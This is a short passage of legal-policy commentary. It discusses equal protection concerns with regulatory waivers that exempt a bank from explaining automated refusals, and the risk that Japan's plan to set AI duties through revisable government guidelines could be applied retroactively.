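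Waivers raise equal protection problems. If one bank is exempt from the duty to explain automated refusals, its rejected customers have fewer rights than those of other banks, and its rivals pay to comply with a duty that it escapes. American courts usually accept unequal economic rules that have a rational purpose, such as learning from a limited trial. A court applying the proportionality test would ask whether officials could have learned as much without suspending the duty. The safest waivers therefore relax duties owed to the state, such as licensing and filing, and leave duties owed to individuals in place. Opening the scheme to every company that meets published conditions would address the rivals' objection.

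Flexible guidance also becomes a problem once it carries penalties. Japan plans to leave the technical details of its new duties to government guidelines so that they can change as quickly as AI models do. That is sensible for advice, but with enforceable duties, officials could change what a company must do to avoid an order without asking parliament. A company could fairly object if officials judged its March release by a guideline issued in May. Dating each version and applying the one in force at the time would keep most of the speed and give courts a fixed standard.
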